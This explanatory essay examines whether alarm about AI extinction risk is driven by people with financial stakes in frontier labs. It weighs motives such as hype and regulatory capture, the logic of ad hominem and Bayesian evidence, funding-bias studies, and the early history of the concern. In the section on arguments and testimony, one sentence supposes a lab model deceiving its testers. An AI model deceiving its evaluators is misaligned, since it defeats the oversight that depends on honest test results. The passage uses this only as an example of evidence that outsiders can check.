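# Is concern about AI risk driven by people with a financial stake in large AI companies?

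## What is claimed, and what each version predicts

AI risk concern is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. It does not include worry about harms AI already causes, such as discrimination by automated systems or the spread of deepfakes. Some of the best-known people who voice this concern run or work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). This has led to a long-running dispute. Some commentators say the warnings come mainly from people who profit from them. Others answer that most people who are concerned have no financial stake in the industry and often criticise it.

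The dispute intensified in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". Within days, critics responded that all this served the companies' interests. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories about rogue machines attract press coverage and impress investors. In October, Scott Alexander replied to such critics in "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot", on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

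A similar exchange took place in May 2023, when more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, dismissed the statement as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it bluffing, but then told the magazine that most of the signatories meant well. Many critics similarly accept that the people warning about AI believe what they say, and object on other grounds.

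### The two claims

The corporate-interest claim is that people with a financial stake in large AI companies are the main force driving concern about AI risk. In the strongest version, they do this deliberately. Atal Ahmadzai described "a calculated campaign of fearmongering" that lets companies blame their machines for their own failures, in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), written for the website Foreign Policy In Focus. A weaker version doesn't require a plan. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that the warnings help sell the technology, "intentional or not", and that the risks could still be real. Proof that Amodei is sincere would be strong evidence against Ahmadzai's version but not against Serazio's.

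The outside-critics claim is that people who criticise the large AI companies and have no financial stake in them dominate discussion of AI risk. These people tend to gather in the effective altruism movement and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, linked websites where much early and current writing on AI risk appears. The Alignment Forum is for research and restricts who may post. Effective altruism tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and it supplies a large share of the funds and staff for work on AI risk.

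Belonging to these circles does not make someone an outsider to the AI industry, though. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, observed that effective altruists and "rationalists" (the community around LessWrong) are everywhere among both the people building AI and those raising the alarm. *What just happened?*, an essay by a writer sympathetic to the cause, faults the community for "its lack of criticism of AGI companies until recently" (AGI is AI that rivals humans across the board). A commenter under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, told fellow members that they might have to give up their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry".

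The two claims compete, but both could be false. A university scientist who fears extinction, owns no AI shares and has never criticized OpenAI in writing fits neither. If most worried people were like that, it would be wrong to explain the concern by financial interest or to describe it as hostility to the companies.

Alexander defends a narrower claim than the outside-critics one. On Astral Codex Ten, he first argues that experts with no tie to the big companies worry just as much as those inside, citing a survey of AI researchers and individuals such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. Second, he argues that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies: Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, Elon Musk spoke of it in 2014, and Sam Altman wrote about it ten months before he started OpenAI. Finally, he argues that the alleged plots,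 if real, would be "incredibly dumb".

The individuals on his list are weaker evidence than they look because Hinton, Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon had all worked at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic before they spoke as independents. His argument therefore depends mostly on the survey. The early dates are strong evidence of what these men believed in 2013 or 2015, but weaker evidence of why a company aiming for a stock-market listing chooses to publicise the belief in 2026.

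### The alleged motives

One alleged motive is hype. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (*The Psychology of AI Doom*), that a few founders have used the supposed dangers of AI to attract investors, on the reasoning that a technology "so powerful that it can destroy the world" must be worth a great deal. Serazio extended this reasoning to customers, who might assume that a system able to end civilisation could also manage their email. But alarm also frightens legislators. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the warnings of September 2026 "a massive failure" as marketing, because they invited pauses on data centres and threatened the labs' listings.

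Another alleged motive is to distract from the harms AI already causes. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared the labs with the tobacco companies. Cigarette executives met in New York in December 1953 and agreed to sow doubt by saying that more research was needed, whatever the science showed. Kayser-Bril argued that AI executives instead "shift attention towards potential threats", so that harms which regulators could act on today look small. His main evidence comes from the European Commission, whose 2021 documents did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later she pressed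 to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

That sequence fits the distraction story, but it also fits a politician taking the warning seriously and separately wanting lighter rules for European business. Kayser-Bril himself thought a secret meeting was unlikely and supposed that the executives just saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement, rejected the choice between the two kinds of harm. He told reporters it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

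The third motive, and the most popular according to Alexander, is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. A Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial, reprinted in the Times Leader as *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*, argues that big firms help write the rules, newcomers cannot afford to comply, and the incumbents gain "quasi-permanent status atop the AI industry", perhaps with protection from lawsuits as well. Ng had similarly complained that large companies pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who release their models openly. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who examined technology executives' statements about extinction for The Obsolete Newsletter in late 2024, wrote that critics on the left had popularised the conspiracy argument and that the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance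 had since taken up versions of it.

Commentators often conflate these motives, but a firm that wants to distract lawmakers wants fewer rules, while one that wants to capture regulation needs lawmakers to pass some. A firm could have both motives if it sought light rules on the harms its products do now and heavy rules on anyone who might build a rival product later. That is a specific claim, which the lobbying record can support or refute. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that the labs want relief from the vast sums they are spending on a race that none of them can win. On that theory, the labs sincerely want a slower pace but give a false reason for wanting it.

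Ng listed more incentives for alarm than most, but he also warned against inferring too much from them. He wrote in The Batch that the motives behind any one person's actions "are hard to guess", and he preferred to argue about what a policy would do.

### Five senses of "driven by"

A good deal of the quarrel comes from the phrase "driven by", which can refer to at least five things.

Who first held the concern (its origin) is a separate question from who holds it now (its prevalence). The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a book-length case for the concern in *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI was founded at the end of 2015. As for prevalence, the pollster David Shor reported in September 2026 that 64% of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*). Few of those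 voters can have drawn a salary from a frontier lab.

Support means who pays for work on the problem. Technology money can pay for work that goes against the industry's interests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, has received many millions of dollars from Silicon Valley, according to The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the title fairly summarises their view of what the industry is trying to build.

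Reach concerns whose voice the public hears. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a political scramble when the substance of his warning had been in print for years. He argued that this happened because the industry has "been permitted to set the terms of debate", so people who build AI are believed too readily while outside critics are neglected.

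Policy effect concerns whose wishes become rules. When Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that Congress was less qualified to write AI rules than the people building the technology, he was offering the labs this kind of influence. The labs have also sought it. According to *AI #191*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress when the text leaked. The bill would count as policy effect only if Congress enacted it.

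The corporate-interest claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Ball writes in his article that the industry controls the debate (reach) and that the warnings are older than the present panic (origin), so citing Bostrom's publication date does not rebut him. In Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed*, Evan Greer, who directs the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, said that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires" but granted that their warnings deserved attention. She objected to letting them write the safeguards, which is a concern about policy effect. The outside-critics claim can also be true in one sense and false in another, since independent writers could produce most of the text on AI risk while a handful of chief executives got most of the airtime.

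### Whose stake

A stake can be direct or indirect. A direct stake is salary, shares or options in an AI company. An indirect stake is dependence on money from people who hold direct stakes. For example, a researcher at a non-profit has an indirect stake if an investor in Anthropic funds her grant. Indirect stakes are much harder to count, and they can create unexpected incentives, because the donor may gain when the company she criticises does well.

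Some incentives to exaggerate AI risk don't involve a stake in an AI company. Big Technology points out that speaking against the labs can lead to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Ng added that a strict safety law would create customers for firms that sell help in complying with it. Even if these incentives explained every published warning, the corporate-interest claim would be false, because none of the money would come from a stake in a large AI company.

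People who deny the risk also have financial stakes, and theirs are among the largest. At the time of Lovely's survey, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only serving head of a Big Tech company who had said outright that AI threatened human existence. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training AI, had compared the technology to a microwave oven. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Lovely reasoned that if hype about extinction were good business, more of these people would engage in it.

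Lovely also found that Altman and Amodei sounded more optimistic as their companies grew, and suggested that a company no longer needs stories of doom once it is past its early fundraising. That part of his case is now out of date, because in September 2026 both men called for a slower pace while stock-market listings were in prospect. One reader of the original article thought Altman's record looked like that of a man who emphasized the danger while he needed support and played it down once safety got in the way of profit. Lovely largely agreed that this might be true, but guessed that Altman had believed his own warnings in 2015.

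### What each claim predicts

The developers' alarm cannot settle the question by itself because, as Breakthrough Journal notes, people cite it both as proof that the danger is grave and as proof that the companies have a hidden motive. Evidence that would look different depending on which claim is true, such as staff departures, is more useful. Mowshowitz argued in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that if companies were using fear as marketing, they would not discourage their own staff from talking about it, and worried employees would not keep resigning in order to speak. A resignation that forfeits shares is a statement against interest, meaning that the speaker stands to lose money or position if it is believed. A second career as a critic could offset some of that loss, but not necessarily all of it.

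The table lists the predictions and the sense of "driven by" that each kind of evidence tests. For the lobbying row, we assume the motive is regulatory capture; a company whose motive was distraction would focus on defeating rules on present harms. Reach has no row because counting authors or dollars cannot show whose statements the news covered.

| Evidence | If the corporate-interest claim is true | If the outside-critics claim is true |
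|---|---|---|
| Dates (origin) | Concern begins with the companies and grows with their valuations | Concern is older than the companies, and its first holders had nothing to sell |
| Surveys (prevalence) | People in the industry worry more than academics and others outside it | People outside worry as much as insiders, or more |
| Headcounts (prevalence) | Most forum authors and safety researchers work for frontier labs | Most work elsewhere, and many criticise the labs in print |
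| Funding (support) | Most of the money comes from labs, their founders and their investors | Most of the money comes from donors with no holdings in AI companies |
| Lobbying (policy effect) | Labs press for strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford | Labs resist binding rules, and outside groups press for them |
| Departures (motive) | Labs welcome talk of extinction, and worried staff have no need to leave | Labs discourage such talk, and worried staff give up pay or shares to speak |

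## What a speaker's financial interest can and cannot show

Even if every warning about AI came from someone who profits by it, the danger would be the same. Accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. In an essay of the 1940s, C. S. Lewis described a common version, in which people assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight on to explain what caused his error. He gave the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check the man's arithmetic, because studying his psychology cannot settle it.

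Few people can check claims about AI risk for themselves, because whether a future system could escape human control depends on technical judgements about machines that nobody has built yet. A newspaper reader who hears the head of an AI lab predict disaster therefore has to decide how far to trust his judgement, and his financial interest is relevant to that decision.

### Arguments and testimony

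An ad hominem argument attacks the person who makes a claim instead of the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes the "circumstantial" version as alleging that a position is supported by self-interest rather than good evidence. Its example is a study by factory owners that finds their pollution is within the law. Critics may dismiss the study as self-serving, but its measurements could still be sound.

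The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote about such arguments for decades, regarded the fallacious ones as corrupted forms of good arguments, according to a Scientific American summary of his work. His terms differ from the encyclopedia's. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton, 1993) uses "bias" for the charge that a speaker has something to gain, and "circumstantial" only for the charge that her conduct or commitments contradict what she says. The AI labs face both charges. "You only say that because it sells your product" alleges bias, while "If you believe that, why are you building it?" is circumstantial.

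Krabbe and Walton illustrate bias with Wilma, who argues that reports exaggerate the problem of acid rain and that action would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think this is a useful contribution, assuming Wilma had not mentioned the job. But if she had said that acid rain was a grave problem, Bob could have asked why she was helping to cause it. They call this the Houtlosser Dilemma. The head of an AI lab is in a worse position than Wilma, because critics can allege bias whichever side he takes. They can say he is protecting sales if he says that AI is safe, and advertising its power if he says it could end the world. Since the accusation would have followed either statement, it can't help anyone decide which statement is true.

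They answer that a charge of bias shifts the burden of proof onto the speaker, who must then have a fair chance to meet it. Wilma could admit that people would expect a coal director to hold her view, and then cite an investigation by an independent agency. An AI lab could similarly cite agreement from experts it does not pay.

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, lists questions for testing ad hominem attacks. One is whether the critic concludes only that the speaker's credibility is in doubt, or that what she says is false. His example is a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child may reasonably question the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to conclude that smoking is harmless.

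Walton also asks whether the argument depends on the speaker's credibility. If the parent shows the child a picture of a diseased lung, the child can judge it without trusting the parent. Similarly, if a lab publishes an experiment in which its model deceives the testers, and outsiders can repeat it, the lab's finances soon stop mattering, but they matter a great deal if its chief executive offers only a percentage chance of catastrophe. Sometimes the speaker can also explain the inconsistency. The parent might say that she has tried to stop and that nicotine is addictive, which is a further reason for the child not to start. Heads of labs tend to say that rivals would build the technology anyway, with less care. Critics may find this explanation convenient, but it removes the contradiction between fearing AI and building it.

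*Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* goes further than Walton. It argues that people don't commit the fallacy in real life, because those who allege bias only mean to warn others to be careful. One of its cases is a 2005 talk on climate change. The speaker claimed on a slide that people with much to lose from a change of policy were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. When someone asked what the audience should conclude, he answered that these critics had no scientific interest in the truth. Later, by email, he agreed that he had meant the audience to scrutinise such work. The case supports the paper less than it could, because his first answer claimed much more than his second.

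Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone might accept that Amodei's shares don't refute his claims about AI risk and still come away thinking the risk is smaller.

### Lying, motivated reasoning and selection

Someone with a stake in a company may express a belief about its product for several reasons. She may be lying, as at least some executives must be if Ahmadzai's theory of a calculated campaign is right. She may be sincere but have talked herself into a convenient belief by checking unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Or she may have taken the job because she already held the belief. In that case, known as selection, the money does not explain the belief.

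Anthropic's founding shows how concern about AI can lead people to acquire a financial stake in it. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a dozen other former OpenAI employees started the company in 2021 with a mission to put safety first, according to a Fortune article quoted by Astral Codex Ten. A company that recruits on that basis will attract people who already worry about AI, even if owning its shares never changes anyone's mind. A survey would then find that Anthropic's shareholders fear AI more than most people do, which would seem to confirm that financial interest drives the concern even though the shares hadn't caused it.

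Selection can also work in the other direction, since people who enjoy a technology are more likely to make a career of it. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) suspects that AI researchers have gained more from technology than most people and think better of it as a result. She cites a 2022 analysis of 100 prominent AI papers, which found that 2% mentioned any possible harm from the work. But researchers may worry about harms they don't mention in their papers.

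These explanations predict different things. A liar says one thing in public and another in private. A motivated reasoner changes her mind after she acquires the stake, or as it grows. Someone who took the job because of the belief held it beforehand, and should still hold it after selling her shares. One person can fit more than one description. A researcher who joined a lab because she feared AI already believed in the danger before she was paid, but her salary may make her more inclined to think that her own employer is the right one to build it. Money might therefore affect what people at the labs want done more than it affects how frightened they are.

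David Karpf argues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that the people raising the alarm are sincere, but that their sincerity is no reason to believe them. Writing two days after Coxon's warning, he rejected the idea that it was just marketing, though he expected it to produce another round of hype. He blames the Rationalist community for the alarm. He says that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to this community, that their careers, fortunes and romances are tied to it, and that they have talked themselves into the same extreme conclusions. If he is right, money is only part of what they have at stake, and ideology is driving the alarm. That would weaken the corporate-interest claim. It would not support the outside-critics claim either, since an unpaid writer on LessWrong would be no more impartial than an Anthropic employee.

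Karpf gives no count to support "practically the entire AI safety community". He also says that Rationalists think too highly of their own reasoning to want government or civil society to intervene, and that at most they would want governments to adopt what industry leaders had already agreed. Yet Soares, who runs one of the community's oldest institutes, has been seeking out members of Congress. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes a reporter's account, in which Soares says that about six of them came through one meeting in September with urgent questions. Karpf also writes that Altman, Musk and Amodei will say whatever suits their immediate interest. That is hard to reconcile with their being sincere, unless he means that we should believe their fears but not their promises.

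### A worked example

A listener can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, to work out how much a speaker's motive should matter. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 10% probability that the risk is serious. If it is serious, any expert will warn of it with probability 90%, whatever her interests. If it is not, the probability of a warning is 30% for an independent expert, who may be mistaken, 80% for one who gains by warning, and 10% for one who loses by it.

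In 1,000 hypothetical situations of this kind, each with one independent expert, the risk is serious in 100. Experts warn in 90 of those 100, and in 270 of the 900 where the risk is not serious. The risk is therefore serious in 90 of the 360 situations with a warning, or 25%. The same calculation for the other experts gives the rest of the table.

| Who warns (illustrative figures) | Chance of a warning if the risk is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Probability that the risk is serious, after the warning |
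|---|---|---|---|
| An independent expert | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| An expert who gains by warning | 90% | 80% | about 11% |
| An expert who loses by warning | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The warning from the expert who gains barely changes the listener's initial 10% estimate of the probability of danger, and it doesn't lower it. A self-interested warning would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and even a shameless liar has no reason to behave like that. The executives' interest is therefore at most a reason to ignore their alarm, and it is a mistake to take that alarm as a sign that the danger is fictitious.

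People who would lose by warning often keep quiet even when the danger is real. Their warnings can still be strong evidence, because the strength depends on how many times more likely they are to warn when the danger is serious than when it is not. If such a person warned in 45% of the serious cases and 5% of the others, a listener who had put the chance of serious danger at 10% would still raise it to 50% on hearing the warning.

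Deciding which row a speaker belongs in is harder. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI, while Big Technology calls them a marketing disaster. A listener who thought both views equally likely would expect a false warning 45% of the time and would finish at 18%. Karpf raises a similar doubt about Coxon, who gave up a well-paid job. He predicted that Coxon would most likely have another job in AI safety within a week. If that prospect raised the chance of a false warning from 10% to 20%, the 50% in the table would fall to 33%.

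Counting warnings requires the same care. Three warnings from experts who each made up their minds separately would take the listener from 10% to 75%, and ten would leave her almost certain. But if all ten took their view from the same book or circle of friends, an error in that source would mislead them all, and the listener should stay close to the 25% that one warning gives her. Karpf's point about the Rationalists is strongest here, and it would be just as strong if none of them had ever earned money from AI. A shared source is a reason not to treat the ten warnings as independent, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong. Ten people may have read the same argument and agreed with it because it is a good one.

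An employee's silence can also be misleading. If labs do discourage staff from talking about extinction, an employee who says nothing in public may be just as worried as one who resigned.

### Evidence from drugs and tobacco

The 80% in the table is invented, but medical researchers have measured how far conclusions follow funding. In 2017 Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, published a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues of research comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often, yet they did no worse on the usual checks for bias. Something else must account for the gap, such as leaving poor results unpublished or comparing the drug with a weak rival, and an honest scientist can work on a study designed that way.

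Ties to the tobacco industry were associated with a much larger difference. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. They found that 94% of the articles by authors with industry ties concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. Passive smoking is harmful, so these are error rates, and they are further apart than the 80% and 30% in the worked example. Some of the difference may exist because tobacco companies could choose to support scientists who already doubted the harm.

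If financial interest affected AI experts only as much as it affected the drug studies, their warnings would be only modestly weaker evidence. Raising the independent expert's 30% chance of a false warning by a third gives 40%, and the listener would then put the chance that the warning is true at 20% instead of 25%.

It is less clear whether the comparison with drug and tobacco companies suggests that AI companies would overstate the risks of their products or understate them. Drug and tobacco companies paid for work that tended to conclude that their products were effective or harmless. Hiscott compares AI firms with tobacco firms because the AI firms do a large share of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive about it. She quotes S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".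 An AI company most resembles British American Tobacco when it says the evidence of danger is too weak to justify any rules.

This influence may also affect university researchers. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty had at some point worked for Big Tech or taken its money. If AI follows the tobacco pattern, those ties would lead academics to play down the risk, and surveys of them would understate the concern.

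Hiscott concedes that the comparison has limits, because some leaders of AI companies publicise the risks. She offers the cynical explanation that they overstate the danger so that regulators will see them as the only people able to manage it. This could be happening, but the sponsorship studies don't support it. They measured bias in favour of a product, and a forecast that the product may kill everyone does not obviously favour it. Security companies might be a closer parallel, since they gain when customers fear burglars or hackers. But they sell protection against other people's crimes, whereas an AI lab is warning about its own product. The evidence from other industries therefore gives a stronger reason to discount a lab's reassurances than its warnings.

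### Bootleggers and Baptists

Even if some of the alarm is self-interested, the rest may not be. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle used American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays to describe how moral and self-interested support can combine. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they had no legal competition for one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers benefited without having to argue for it publicly. The two groups didn't need to deceive each other or even communicate.

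Evidence that a lab would profit from a rule does not show that everyone who wants the rule is a front for the lab, or that the rule is bad. It is more useful to look for where the lab and the rule's other supporters want different things. A bootlegger wants the legal liquor shops shut but does not want the police to raid his own still. Similarly, a lab that wanted protection from competitors would favour a licence that it could easily obtain and a newcomer could not. It would not favour a limit on its own next model, which a campaigner who feared extinction would care about most.

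The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* divides the people who warn about AI in much the same way. One group is ideological believers, whom it associates with effective altruism. The other is companies such as Anthropic, whose talk of danger can help promote a stock-market listing reportedly worth $2 trillion. It grants that most of them are sincere, but objects that both groups want to put a few approved people in charge and shut out independent open-source developers and smaller companies. It also says that the believers would prefer to halt AI development altogether, which would shut out Anthropic too. By its own account, then, the alliance lasts only as long as the believers accept control by a few people instead of a halt.

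People who warn of regulatory capture can have a financial interest too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, used Yandle's terms in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers were executives who would profit from barriers to competition, and he suggested that people who take salaries or grants to spread panic about AI are probably bootleggers too. Strict rules on AI could cost his own firm money. That doesn't make him wrong about capture, just as Amodei's shares don't make him wrong about extinction. A reader can check the claim without trusting Andreessen by looking at a particular bill and working out which companies could afford to comply.

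The same arithmetic applies to reassurances as to warnings. Suppose the independent expert in the worked example says AI is safe whenever she does not warn, so she reassures in 10% of serious cases and 70% of the others. After hearing her reassurance, a listener should lower the estimated chance that the risk is serious from 10% to under 2%. If an executive who profits when the public is calm would reassure in 70% of serious cases and 95% of the others, his reassurance should lower the estimate only to between 7% and 8%. In an aside about LeCun's company on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander hints at the kind of motive that he refuses to accept as an explanation for Amodei's views. The company is a fair reason to give LeCun's word less weight, but it does not refute his arguments.

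### Questions to ask of any claim about motives

- Does the speaker offer evidence that other people can check, or only her word?
- Would she gain or lose if people believed her, counting future jobs and standing among friends as well as shares?
- Did she hold the view before she had the stake, and did it change as the stake grew?
- Would her critics have alleged a bad motive if she had said the opposite?
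- Did the people who agree with her make up their minds separately?
- Do her critics conclude that her word deserves less weight, or that what she says is false?
- If sincere and self-interested groups support the same rule, which details do they disagree about?
- What does the person making the accusation stand to gain?

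## The record of who was worried before there was money in it

In a lecture in about 1951, Alan Turing, then at the University of Manchester, said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "at some stage" people should expect them to take control. Nobody was selling such machines at the time. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described the problem more precisely in the journal Science. He wrote that if people cannot step in once a machine is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want.

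The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, supplied the argument that later writers built on. When he published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965, he had posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and at the British government-funded Atlas Computer Laboratory. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

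Later writers made that proviso their main subject, but Good was hopeful in 1965. He began his article by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He changed his mind in old age. James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention* describes a 1998 note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". By then he had retired from a professorship at Virginia Tech, and neither opinion had anything to do with how he made his living.

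### From building AI to warning about it

MIRI, the organisation that did most to turn these remarks into a cause, began as an attempt to build a superhuman AI as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 20 and self-taught, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had made money from an internet business, paid for it. Yudkowsky assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself what was right. In essays from 2008, he described giving up this assumption in the early 2000s, after which the institute worked on how to make such a machine safe. Donors paid his salary before and after the change. He had some interest in keeping them concerned, but it was not a stake in a large AI company.

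MIRI was also slower to change from builder to critic than its present reputation suggests. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2014) is the transcript of a meeting in October 2013. In it, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem of "friendly" AI (AI whose goals are safe for people), so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He added that the work could happen outside MIRI. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, listed as an open question whether MIRI should mainly be trying to build a friendly AI itself.

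Universities supported the other main line of work. Nick Bostrom was teaching philosophy at Yale when he wrote "Existential Risks", a 2002 paper that listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* argued that AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, and it became a bestseller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The royalties gave him a modest financial reason to be alarming, but he had already been making the argument for more than a decade.

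LessWrong opened in 2009, mostly to host essays Yudkowsky had written for a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Katja Grace, who now studies the future of AI, met its writers that year. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a post on her blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, she remembers about twenty worried people in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and many more commenting online. Grace had written to Yudkowsky in 2008 to ask why his plan for his life was a good one. She stayed with the group for a few months, arguing with them, and remained unconvinced. When she took a job at MIRI in 2014, most people around her thought the danger was at least ten years away, and they disagreed about whether that made working on it futile. Their warnings are unlikely to have been advertisements for a product, since they didn't expect one soon.

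Grace is writing from memory about her own friends, and MIRI paid her for part of the time. But MIRI's accounts support her picture of a small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

By January 2015 the AI industry had begun to take part in the discussion. That month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended, as did the founders of the Californian start-up Vicarious and of DeepMind, the London lab that Google had bought a year earlier for a reported $400 million or more. Astral Codex Ten describes Elon Musk keeping company there with "powerless nerds" to discuss a technology that didn't exist yet. That description fits Bostrom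 and Yudkowsky but not the founders of the two companies. If there was a time when nobody in the field had money at stake, it was before 2010, when DeepMind was founded.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was worried about AI before he started the company. His 2008 doctoral thesis ends with the thought that a superintelligent machine would have something close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. At the time, his only financial link to the subject was a $10,000 research prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. In 2011, a year after founding DeepMind, he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. His concern came before his shares in DeepMind, but he had wanted to build a superintelligent machine throughout these years.

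Hassabis gave his best-known early warning about AI when DeepMind already existed and needed investors. *The control key* (2023), an article in TIME, describes his visit to Musk's rocket factory, where Musk said he wanted to reach Mars in case war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation ended human life on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and promptly invested $5 million in DeepMind.

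This story supports the corporate-interest claim better than most of the evidence its supporters cite. Hassabis, the founder of an AI lab, told a rich man that AI might destroy humanity, and the man gave the lab money. Hassabis may well have meant the warning as a remark about Mars, and his co-founder's thesis makes it hard to believe that they had made the danger up. But a sincere warning can still attract investment, and the weaker version of the claim requires only that.

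### Checking Alexander's three executives

Alexander cites early statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman to argue his case, and the original documents support him more in some cases than in others.

| | Early statement | Living at the time | First stake in AI | First AI lab he helped to found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Conversation with MIRI, 27 October 2013 | Biophysics research at Stanford | Job at Baidu, late 2014 | Anthropic, 2021 |
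| Musk | CNBC interview, 17 June 2014 | Tesla and SpaceX | DeepMind shares, before January 2014 | OpenAI, December 2015 |
| Altman | Blog post, February 2015 | President of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups | OpenAI, December 2015 | OpenAI, December 2015 |

Amodei's dates are the most convincing. MIRI's (2014) summary of the meeting listed him as a biophysics post-doc and one of three guests from the effective altruism community. He took his first job in AI about a year later, at the Chinese company Baidu under Andrew Ng, and founded Anthropic more than seven years after the meeting.

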